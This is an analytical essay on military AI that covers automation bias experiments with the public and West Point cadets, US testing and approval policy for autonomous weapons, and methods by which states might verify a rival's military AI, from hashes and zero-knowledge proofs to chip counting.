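Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. The staff who reportedly relied on Maven to flag inconsistencies would have made an error of omission.

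The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, or rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system had correct information about the aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead. Crew members reported that the airliner was descending while recorded data showed it climbing.

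Researchers have run few experiments on either error in military settings. One of the largest is Horowitz and Kahn's 2024 study of 9,000 adults from the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom, China and Russia. Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They practised five times with feedback, then did ten rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds.

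In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether the advice would be right or wrong. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people with the most background. But only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both of the study's quiz questions about AI correctly, so the study provides little evidence about people who know the subject well.

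In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice (easier rounds) | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Did not switch when AI advice was correct (easier rounds) | 45.1% | 44.4% |
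| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was well tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. They also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was, which the public barely did. This is encouraging, because a commander who can't check an output in time can at least ask how much the system has been tested.

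Kahn and colleagues count every failure to switch after correct advice as algorithm aversion, and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias in both groups. The figure of about 45 per cent probably overstates aversion. The 516 cadet rounds in this comparison are almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice, so they seem to include rounds in which the cadet kept a correct answer that matched the AI's advice, which isn't a rejection of that advice.

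West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that such training can reduce automation bias, though they acknowledge they can't prove it. When they controlled for background in AI, practice scores, age and sex, cadets were still less likely to follow wrong advice, but background in AI made no significant difference. The cadets' advantage may therefore come from military training in general, or from the kind of people West Point admits. The public also scored barely better than chance in practice, which gave them good reason to take advice.

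The cadets were volunteers aged about 22 who took the test for a tiny amount of course credit, with no lives at stake. The experiment could not detect errors of omission. It supports the modest claim that future officers don't simply accept a machine's recommendations, but it can't show how a tired targeting officer would behave after approving 300 good ones in a row.

Research in other fields gives some reason to worry about that officer. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Better software can therefore weaken the human check on it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a system is wrong 10 per cent of the time and its users catch 80 per cent of the errors, so uncaught errors make up 2 per cent of outputs. An improved version is wrong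 only 2 per cent of the time, but its users check less carefully and catch only 20 per cent of the errors. Uncaught errors then make up 1.6 per cent of outputs, slightly less than before, although the software makes a fifth as many errors.

Airports partly remedy this with software that inserts pictures of fake weapons into the X-ray images of real luggage. This keeps screeners alert and shows supervisors how many of the fakes they miss. A military could similarly plant known errors in its target lists, if it could reliably remove them before anyone fired. It could then measure how many errors its reviewers catch instead of assuming that they catch 90 per cent.

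## How do governments weigh verification against speed of fielding?

Human reviewers miss some errors, so it matters a lot how well a system works before it reaches them. The main US policy on testing autonomous functions covers only weapons and doesn't specify how much testing is enough. Since 2025, the Pentagon has pushed to field AI much faster.

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012. The latest public version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected.

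Both kinds must go through "rigorous" verification and realistic tests against an adaptive enemy. Testers have to look for unexpected behaviour and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms. Any change after the initial operational tests requires "appropriate" testing to ensure that it has not weakened critical safety features.

These duties address several of the difficulties in testing AI. The directive calls for "sufficient confidence" and assigns an under secretary to oversee work on minimum reliability thresholds. But it sets no maximum failure rate or minimum number of trials, so a programme could claim to comply whether it ran 3,000 tests or 30,000.

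Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. A substantial change to the algorithms can require a new approval. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. The exemption for supervised systems would probably cover the Patriot batteries that shot down allied aircraft in 2003. The deputy secretary can waive the senior approvals for urgent military need, but the waiver doesn't cover the testing duties. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has said little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, so outsiders can't judge how strict the reviews are.

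In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the directive, due by 3 September. No new text seems to have become public by early December. Senator Gallego (2026) had asked the Pentagon how the new version would prevent friendly fire, and warned that foreign adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause incidents.

### Does the directive cover decision support?

The directive excludes "systems that are not weapon systems", which seems to rule out software that only recommends targets. But its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes weapon systems that use autonomy to identify possible targets, point them out to operators or rank targets already selected, which is similar to what Maven does.

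The answer therefore depends on whether Maven is part of a weapon system or a separate program that sends information to one. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons with all the related equipment they need, which could support either reading. Even if Maven counted as semi-autonomous, it would need testing but not senior approval. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system, which it acknowledges would require a new definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends tightening the existing definitions instead.

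Missile-warning software is more clearly outside the directive because it doesn't fire weapons, but a false warning of a nuclear attack could do far more harm than a single misdirected missile.

A 2021 Pentagon memo on responsible AI encourages verification and continuous monitoring, but it is not binding. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the officials said their project's requirements did not align with the memo, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage.

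### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that set a target of deploying the latest AI models "within 30 days of public release" and made that target "a primary procurement criterion" for future models (Department of War, 2026).

The strategy lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where officials must remove blockers. It creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements that do not come from statute. Federal law still requires operational tests before a major weapons programme goes into full production. But Directive 3000.09 is policy, not law, so the board's power, read literally, could cover the directive's testing requirements. It isn't publicly known whether the board has waived any of them.

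Hegseth argues for speed because he sees military AI as a race that the side that learns faster will win. He wants to give operators software, collect feedback within days and send out updates faster than an enemy can adapt. He concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but he doesn't estimate either risk in the strategy. He orders officials to measure how quickly systems deploy, how much people use them and how they affect missions, but doesn't mention error rates. The only benchmarks he orders for the models themselves concern "objectivity", by which he means freedom from ideological tuning.

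### Memorandum 11

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which tells the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It replaces a Biden-era memorandum whose accompanying framework required agencies to test high-impact AI in realistic conditions and keep monitoring it.

The new memorandum does include assurance among its four pillars. It requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, even "outside intended operating conditions". That standard is very demanding, because AI systems can fail when the weather changes. The defence secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing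 and verification. Those methods could make testing faster and more consistent, but they don't appear to have become public. The memorandum also calls for an AI test range if Congress provides the money.

The Pentagon also sometimes requires strict verification. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes rules, in force since September 2026, that require the Pentagon's developers to treat AI-written code as unverified and to review and test it about as rigorously as code written by people. A person must approve any change to safety-critical functions. Such checks are easier to require for code, which reviewers can read and test before anyone uses it, than for a target recommendation that a commander wants within minutes.

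### Cuts to the test office

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983 to get an independent view of whether weapons work. The armed services run most of the tests, while the office approves test plans for major programmes and reports on the results. Under Directive 3000.09, the office also sets standards for retesting autonomous weapons after changes.

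In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office's staff cut from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant functions that the law did not require, and he expected to save over $300 million a year. The cut did not abolish any legally required test, and some of the office's work may have duplicated the services' own. But with half the staff, the office can examine fewer systems closely while the number of AI projects is growing.

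Congress may move some testing further from independent oversight. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that a Senate draft of the 2027 defence bill would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget and operational test authority. The command's testers would know the equipment well but would work for the organisation that wanted to field it.

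### Is delay the greater risk?

Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the barriers the Pentagon removed were overdue for removal, but they object that its capacity to evaluate AI has not grown with deployment. They expect this to slow adoption eventually, because operators will learn to distrust a model when nobody has worked out how it fails, and will work around it. The special operators in Somalia did much the same when they disconnected Project Maven's early software.

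Some of their supporting claims are weaker. They write that Memorandum 11 requires deployment within a month, but that deadline comes from the January strategy and is not in the memorandum's public text. They also say that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance, although it gives several officials specific assurance tasks. They report that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority projects and said nothing about their status, which is hard to reconcile with its announcement of Agent Network in June.

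Their main point still holds up. The test office has been cut, and the GAO found that the Pentagon's Responsible AI division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February and was unlikely to fill the rest. The test harness that the Defense Innovation Unit requested might make up for some of the missing staff, but people must still decide what counts as good enough.

Thirty days include about 21 working days, and security approval and installation on classified networks take up some of those. In the remaining days, testers could compare the new model with the old one on the same tasks, measure how much its answers vary between runs, and have a red team attack it. They would not have time to show that serious failures are very rare or to run a long trial with officers.

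The Pentagon also has to repeat this testing for each new model. If each of its eight approved suppliers released one every three months, testers would receive 32 a year, or one about every 11 days. With 30 days to evaluate each model, they would usually be working on two or three at once. They could gain time if suppliers let them start before public release.

One problem with a 300-day test is that, at this pace, three newer versions would be out before it ended. Delay can also leave people working with worse tools. If the overdue replacement for the US targeting database had been in service, it might have passed on the analyst's 2019 correction about the school in Minab.

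The case for speed is especially strong against drones, because troops without a defence may die while they wait for approval. A memo Hegseth signed in September 2026 requires commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Officials who reject a request must sign an explanation, and the services may not repeat a safety review unless a material change creates new risk. The Pentagon reissued the memo in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

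Whether delay is the greater risk depends on the system. Suppose that a new model, if sound, would avoid $g$ errors a day compared with the old one, and that testing it would take $T$ days. There is a probability $c$ that it has a hidden fault, which would add $h$ errors a day until someone noticed after $D$ days. If testing would reliably catch the fault, fielding the model at once causes fewer errors on average only when

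$$(1-c)\,gT > c\,hD$$

Suppose a sound model would avoid 10 errors a day, testing would take 60 days, and a fault would add 60 errors a day until people noticed it after 30 days. Fielding the model immediately would then cause less expected harm than testing it first, as long as the chance of a fault was below 25 per cent. If people took 300 days to notice the fault, the limit would fall to about 3 per cent. If they noticed it in 30 days but each error it caused did 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the limit would be about 0.3 per cent.

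These figures are invented, but they show when Hegseth's argument works. It is strong for software that sorts supply requests, where mistakes do little harm and users soon complain. It is much weaker for target recommendations, because a wrong target can look right until after the strike, and weaker still for missile warning. The argument also relies on good monitoring, but three of the ten officials in the GAO survey didn't know whether their systems would have it.

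Better testing policy can reduce the conflict between speed and safety. In December 2025 the GAO made 13 recommendations for updating the Pentagon's testing policies to get weapons to troops sooner, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025).

### Britain, NATO and China

Britain's main rules are in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. They apply to AI across defence, including decision-support systems that aren't weapons. Teams must manage safety and ethical risks throughout a system's life, and each major part of the ministry must name a senior officer responsible for AI. Like the American directive, the publication sets no general failure rate. There is little public evidence of how well teams follow it. Britain is also under pressure to move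 fast. Its 2025 defence review included a promise to build a "digital targeting web" linking sensors and weapons by 2027.

NATO mostly sets common standards and leaves its members to approve their own weapons. Its 2021 AI strategy committed allies to six principles, including reliability and traceability, and a review board has since worked on a way to certify that systems meet them. A revised strategy in 2024 called for a shared network of test facilities. NATO also bought its own version of Maven in 2025. When it announced the deal, it presented the six months from requirement to purchase as an achievement but gave no test results.

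In a 2021 position paper, China called on states to make military AI safe, reliable and controllable and to keep weapons under human control, but it has not published a counterpart to Directive 3000.09 or test results for particular systems. In 2024, Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found defence experts worried about several obstacles to military AI, including poor data and weak testing. Those worries may reflect real problems, but experts who want money to fix problems also have reason to stress them. The White House asserts in Memorandum 11 that America's competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". Public evidence is too weak to confirm that, or to show that China fields systems faster because it tests them less.

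### Legal review of software that changes

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to determine whether using a new weapon or method of warfare would break international law "in some or all circumstances". Britain and China have joined the protocol. The United States has not ratified it, but has reviewed weapons under its own policy since the 1970s. States don't have to publish these reviews.

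In a legal review, lawyers first check whether a treaty bans the weapon. They then ask whether it would cause unnecessary suffering and whether its users can direct it at military targets. To answer the last question for an autonomous weapon, they need to know how often it mistakes civilians for soldiers, in which conditions, and what an operator can do about it. They get this information from testers, so the review can't be much more reliable than the tests.

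An ordinary bomb changes little after its legal review, but updating the model weights in an AI weapon can change which objects it treats as targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross advises states to review modified weapons again, and Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of modifications. Neither specifies how large a change to a model must be to require a new review. Lawyers may never keep up if they have to review every update, but if they review only major redesigns, a series of small updates could substantially change a weapon without further legal review.

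The September counter-drone memo calls for lawyers to finish weapon reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. For a model that changed every 30 days, a 10-day review would take up a third of each cycle, and testers would need time before that to produce the information. Lawyers could instead approve a range of changes in advance, as US medical-device regulators can. This would suit a weapon with a narrow task, such as shooting down drones over a base, but it would be harder for software that changes in ways its developers can't predict.

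Decision-support software may escape review altogether. The counter-drone memo exempts systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, from extensive legal review. That is sensible for a microphone that detects propellers, but the exemption could also cover a program that recommends people or buildings as targets, because such a program isn't obviously a weapon. Some lawyers argue that it should count as a means or method of warfare because it influences whom an army attacks. Even then, a review could only approve the program in general, and commanders would still have to decide whether each recommended target was lawful.

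## Can a state verify what a rival's system will do?

A government can test its own software, but it can seldom test a rival's, which runs on secret networks operated by people who may want to mislead it. Arms inspectors have dealt with secretive rivals before, though. By the end of the 1980s, they could distinguish Soviet SS-20 missiles from SS-25s by measuring the neutrons they emitted, usually without seeing the missiles themselves.

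### Counting warheads through a closed canister

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It covered the SS-20, which carried three warheads, but not the longer-range SS-25, which carried one. Fujimoto and Benz call the two missiles externally identical, but Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993) describes a narrower problem in a passage available online as FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*. The SS-25 travelled in a sealed canister on a truck, and American negotiators feared that some canisters might conceal SS-20s. The SS-25 was slightly larger, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*, so an SS-20 could have fitted inside an SS-25 canister.

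A missile with three warheads produces a different pattern of neutrons outside its canister than a missile with one. In the summer of 1989 an American team took readings at one SS-20 base and one SS-25 base, and their Soviet escorts confirmed the data on the spot. Later inspectors compared each canister with these benchmarks. If a reading differed by more than 50 per cent, the Soviets had to open the canister. Even if every reading was within that limit, the inspectors could pick one canister at random and have it opened. An inspection lasted no more than 24 hours.

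The random opening guarded against tricks that might fool the detector, such as an SS-20 with two of its warheads removed. If one of a base's nine canisters held such a missile, a single random opening would find it one time in nine. Ten inspections, each with a new random choice, would find it at least once about 69 per cent of the time.

This worked because the treaty depended on a physical difference that both sides could measure and that was hard to disguise. The measurements also revealed few Soviet secrets. According to *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a summary from Sandia National Laboratories, they were the treaty's only verification provision that dealt with the nuclear parts of the weapons. But the inspectors verified only what the missile was, which is much easier than verifying what somebody will do with it. They never learned where an SS-25 was aimed, or in what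 circumstances Soviet commanders would fire it.

### Why software is harder to inspect

Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that a weapon with advanced software may look just like a simple one, and that inspectors can't see a vehicle's algorithm even if its sensors are visible. They also note that a state can update its software as soon as the inspectors leave. Because software can be copied, a state could show inspectors one model and keep another on a small drive, whereas hiding an SS-20 missile meant hiding a large vehicle and its crew.

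States sometimes sign agreements that nobody checks. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), at Uppsala University, analysed 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40 per cent of the weapons they regulate have no oversight. Lamberth and Scharre note that the bans on landmines and cluster munitions have had some success without formal inspections. However, they argue that arms control works best for weapons that aren't especially valuable, and many militaries think AI is.

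### Can AI reach the trigger?

Mittelsteadt proposes checking whether AI can control a particular function at all, which spares inspectors from having to read a neural network. For example, the owner of an armed drone might promise that only a person can order it to fire. The owner keeps most of the drone closed to inspectors, including its operating system and navigation, and they assume that AI runs those parts. The owner opens the subsystem that releases the weapons, and the inspectors trace where its commands can come from. If every command comes from a human operator through software the inspectors can read, the drone passes. If any command could come from a closed part, they have to assume that AI could fire the weapons.

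The safest arrangement is no connection between the closed parts and the weapons. Where they must communicate, Mittelsteadt proposes a checkpoint, a short program that passes some messages and blocks others. It might let a navigation AI send target coordinates but never the command to fire. Inspectors could read a program that short, and engineers might be able to prove that it works.

A quicker first check would be to search the weapons subsystem for specialised AI chips. Finding none is only mildly reassuring, because ordinary processors can also run AI, though more slowly, and may be good enough for a small drone.

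Few existing weapons have such separate parts, so states would have to introduce the design gradually as they build new weapons. A more serious problem for decision support is that the inspection confirms only that a person gives the order to fire. The drone would pass even if that person spent 20 seconds approving whatever a targeting program recommended, and the inspectors would learn nothing about how the rival chooses its targets.

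### Sealed records of who decided

In 2021 a United Nations report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, the head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone that way. Outsiders have no good way to settle such a dispute.

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposes using records to check whether a human operator or the weapon itself chose a target. Each time a remotely operated weapon attacked, its owner would store what the sensors showed, what the operator saw and what the operator ordered. The owner would keep this record secret but immediately compute a short digital fingerprint of it, which a treaty organisation could hold. If someone later alleged that the weapon had chosen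 its own target, the organisation would ask for the record and compute the fingerprint again. The two fingerprints would differ if the record had been altered since the attack.

Altmann argues in *Verification Is Possible* (2024) that secure records can help prove that people controlled an attack. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann expect the risk of exposure to deter cheating, especially alongside routine inspections and national intelligence. That seems reasonable for large-scale cheating, but a digital fingerprint can't show that a record was honest when it was made. A state could film an operator pressing a disconnected button, or claim that the record was lost with the drone.

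The evidence also becomes available only after the attack. It might calm a dispute about an accident if the accuser trusts it, but a government can't use it to predict how a rival's drones will behave. And around 40 countries now have armed drones, so a useful treaty would need many more signatories than the INF Treaty's two.

### What a matching hash proves

The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a fixed-length string that software computes from any file. SHA-256, a common method, turns "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba. Capitalizing the "h" changes the beginning to 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct an unknown file from its hash, or to make a second file with the same hash.

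Suppose State A declares that the model on its patrol drones never selects a target by itself. Inspectors from State B record the model file's hash, a 64-character string that reveals nothing useful about the weights. Six months later they return, hash the file on one of the drones, and get the same string. They can be almost certain that the file hasn't changed.

Inspectors still don't know whether State A's declaration was ever true, because the hashes would match even if the model had selected targets all along. They also don't know whether the drone uses this file when it flies. Its computer could store the declared file for inspectors to find and load a different one before take-off. With an AI agent, inspectors can learn little from even the right file, because the agent's memory also affects what it does.

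Mittelsteadt suggests fitting weapons with a device that regularly hashes their code and broadcasts the result. He also suggests a sensor that learns the normal pattern of electromagnetic emissions from a weapon's computer and reports any change. In DARPA-funded research, a nearly identical method detected malware more than 99 per cent of the time. However, both devices are theoretical as treaty tools, and wear or radar jamming can also change a computer's emissions.

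Even a device that worked perfectly might lead states to misread each other. Lamberth and Scharre warn that a state might improve its software on the eve of a conflict and set off an alert that others would mistake for a violation. Militaries that want to update models every few weeks would set off alerts constantly. States could avoid these alerts by fixing the code permanently in hardware, but then they couldn't repair its faults.

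### Proving a computation without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. To use one on a neural network, the owner first commits to the weights $w$ by publishing something like a hash. For a given input $x$ and output $y$, the owner's computer then produces a proof that

$$y = F_w(x)$$

where $F$ is the network's arithmetic. The verifier checks the proof without seeing $w$. This goes further than a hash of a stored file, because it ties a particular output to the declared weights.

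The main obstacle has been the time needed to produce a proof, which is falling quickly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an established system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a language model with 7 billion parameters and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. The system in *Sable* (2026) needs 40 to 64 times less proving time per parameter and token (a fragment of text) than zkLLM, although part of the gain comes from a faster chip. It takes roughly 15 to 24 milliseconds per token on a model with 32 billion parameters. Sable's proofs aren't yet zero-knowledge, so a military couldn't rely on them to keep its weights secret. FlashProve, another system, produces zero-knowledge proofs and takes 0.56 trillionths of a second per token for each parameter in use.

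At FlashProve's rate, an agent that used 100 billion parameters to process 100,000 tokens of documents and plans would need about 93 minutes of proving. Several machines could share the work, but this is probably an underestimate because FlashProve's result comes from texts of only 1,024 tokens. Attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to the others, takes more computation per token as texts grow. *NanoZK* (2026) also identifies attention as the bottleneck when models get larger.

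Spot checks are much faster. In the protocol from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the owner commits to every intermediate number in a run within 6 milliseconds and then reveals only those along a sampled path through the network. Checking them takes about 12 milliseconds. But a single check reveals some of the weights to the verifier and could miss a small deception elsewhere in the network.

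Proving how someone trained a model is harder still. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models of up to 13 billion parameters, and for the largest, proving a 512-token sample took 131 seconds. At that rate, one machine would take about 8,000 years to cover a training run of a trillion tokens, so verifiers would have to check only samples of the run.

Even if a proof took no time or computing power to produce, it would cover only an output that already exists. It wouldn't show what the model would recommend given different radar data or whether the input came from a real sensor, and it wouldn't rule out a hidden backdoor. Militaries may find these proofs most practical after an incident, when a state could prove that its declared model produced the output in a sealed record.

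### Counting chips

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, and these are physical things that inspectors can find. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how states could check such work. Inspectors would confirm that declared data centres did what their owners say, and would also look for undeclared chips.

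The first part works like an audit. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, which gives 21.6 million chip-hours. The owner supplies logs, and inspectors repeat a sample of the logged work on computers both sides trust, or compare the logs with the building's power use. If they can account for 97 per cent of the total, they then check whether a forbidden training run could fit into the remaining 648,000 chip-hours. A very large run wouldn't fit, but a target recogniser might need only 32 chips for a week, or 5,376 chip-hours, so there would be room for about 120 such runs.

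Baker and colleagues' verification methods cover only the use of thousands of high-end chips over several months, and they note that small-scale AI may often suffice for narrow military purposes. Better algorithms also reduce the computing needed for a given result. Lamberth and Scharre cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach one standard of image recognition halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. If that continued, a run just large enough to declare today would need a sixteenth as much computing in three years.

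Chip monitoring can alert a state that a rival is training a large AI model. The state would learn little about how a weapon makes decisions, because the same chips could train a chatbot or a battle-planning system, and a finished model can run on far fewer chips than were used to train it.

Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent layers of verification. The three technical layers are security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They expect a full set to give states confidence eventually, but states will probably be able to evade the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. Their working paper has not been formally peer reviewed and is based on published research and 18 expert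 interviews. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, similarly think that inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately, but that most other mechanisms need years of research.

The speeds below are rough estimates, and they assume that the rival cooperates.

| Mechanism | Readiness | What the rival must expose | Speed |
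|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing commands to the trigger | Needs weapons designed for it | Code and wiring of a few subsystems | Days per visit, and out of date after an update |
| Sealed records | Uses known techniques, but needs a treaty body | Full records of disputed attacks | Days or weeks after an incident |
| Hash of a stored file | Ready | Access to the file's location | Seconds to minutes |
| Device that confirms which code is running | Theoretical | Constant access to the weapon | Seconds |
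| Zero-knowledge proof of an output | Laboratory systems, for models of up to tens of billions of parameters | Very little | Seconds to hours |
| Visits to data centres | Ready | Number and location of chips | Days |
| Chip features, data taps and sensors | Years of research for most versions | Records of computing, filtered to protect secrets | Continuous |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Ready | Access to staff | Unpredictable |

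The verification mechanisms that are ready mostly show how many chips a rival has or whether a file has changed. A government couldn't use any of the eight to determine, in the minutes a missile alert lasts, how the rival's warning software will interpret its next radar reading.

### Why assurance costs secrecy

Missile inspections had to show enough to reassure one side without helping it to attack the other. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, two political scientists, see this trade-off as an important reason why arms control is rare. Suppose that $t_{\min}$ is the least access that would reassure a state, and $t_{\max}$ is the most that its rival would tolerate. They can agree only if

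$$t_{\min} \le t_{\max}$$

The INF Treaty met this condition easily, because a neutron reading taken outside a canister showed which missile was inside without helping anyone destroy it.

A state may never be able to verify a rival's targeting software without learning how to defeat it. To predict what the rival's recogniser will do, the state needs to know which objects the recogniser mistakes for launchers and which launchers it misses. The state could then use that knowledge to disguise its own launchers, so the information that would reassure it is what the rival most needs to keep secret.

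Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, explain that the problem is worse for some technologies than others, depending on how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses and how deeply the technology is integrated into civilian industry. A missile silo is easy to recognise and has no civilian use. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who examines one may also see a company's trade secrets. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, uses their comparison to place large AI data centres somewhere in between. The buildings are big and use a lot of electricity, but the same chips may serve scientists, companies and spies.

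Military decision systems look closer to the fermenter. Maven's language models have come from a commercial company, so an inspector who studied one would be studying a product the company also sells to civilians.

Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, argues that better monitoring technology can narrow the room for agreement, even though it lets a state learn more from less access. His test case is a deal in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. Suppose inspectors need 40 per cent of a data centre's records to check this, and the owner is willing to hand over 60. Better analysis might reduce the requirement to 30 per cent, but it would also let the inspectors extract more secrets from each record, such as how fast the laboratory works or where it is short of chips. If the owner then offered only 25 per cent, the deal would no longer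 be possible. The owner also has to worry that a rival could keep the records and learn more from them with future software.

Domestic politics can make this worse. Less access leaves more uncertainty, which opponents of a deal can use to demand stricter checks, and those require more access. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. The numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept, not a seismologist's calculation. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

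The numbers above are invented, and nobody has measured which effect is larger for AI. Better analysis of satellite pictures could make agreement possible in more cases, because a state can use them without asking its rival for access. Daley accepts this. He proposes monitoring channels that reveal whether a state is complying and as little else as possible, with tests of how much they leak. He also wants rivals to test monitoring methods together before they negotiate. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades, and AI would change greatly in that time.

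### Is any limit on military AI verifiable?

Fujimoto and Benz write that there is currently no method of verifying whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. This is hard to dispute, since states can't verify it even for their own models. If two nations used such models to guide their decisions, promises about how each would behave in a crisis would be less reliable, but inspectors could still count missiles. Fujimoto and Benz therefore go too far when they claim that no arms control agreement could realistically be enforced in that situation.

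One proposal is to limit the computing power that goes into military AI. Its proponents suspect that computing power is a better indicator of danger in military AI than in AI generally, though they present this as a hypothesis to test. Small models may be enough for many military purposes, which counts against the hypothesis, at least for weapons, but it could still hold for large models that advise on strategy.

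Lamberth and Scharre think states can verify some limits if they choose ones that outsiders can observe. A state worried about swarms of small autonomous drones could seek a ban on all small armed drones, however simple their software. Several Cold War treaties took this approach, limiting whole classes of missiles because nobody could easily check which ones carried nuclear warheads. States could also agree on how uncrewed ships should behave near other vessels, and sailors could see whether the ships complied.

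These limits can be too broad, since a ban on all small armed drones would also remove harmless or useful ones. A software update could also change a ship's behaviour overnight. The approach doesn't cover most decision-support software, because a program that ranks targets or interprets radar has no payload to weigh. Lamberth and Scharre themselves say that a rival probably couldn't observe restrictions on AI in nuclear command.

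In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) expect China to sign an agreement and cheat, while American courts hold American companies to it. They also argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, so the same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could see. They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing their main passage on verification, and that they edited it. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and the legal brief is a good example of why inspection is hard.

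The historical evidence for their argument is mixed. They say the Soviet Union, and later Russia, had an extremely poor record of complying with treaties. But by the end of May 1991 both sides had eliminated all the missiles they had declared under the INF Treaty, and each had carried out 60 short-notice inspections. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty with a new cruise missile, and withdrew in 2019. The inspections had ended in 2001, and even if they had continued, neutron readings outside SS-25 canisters would not have revealed a different missile.

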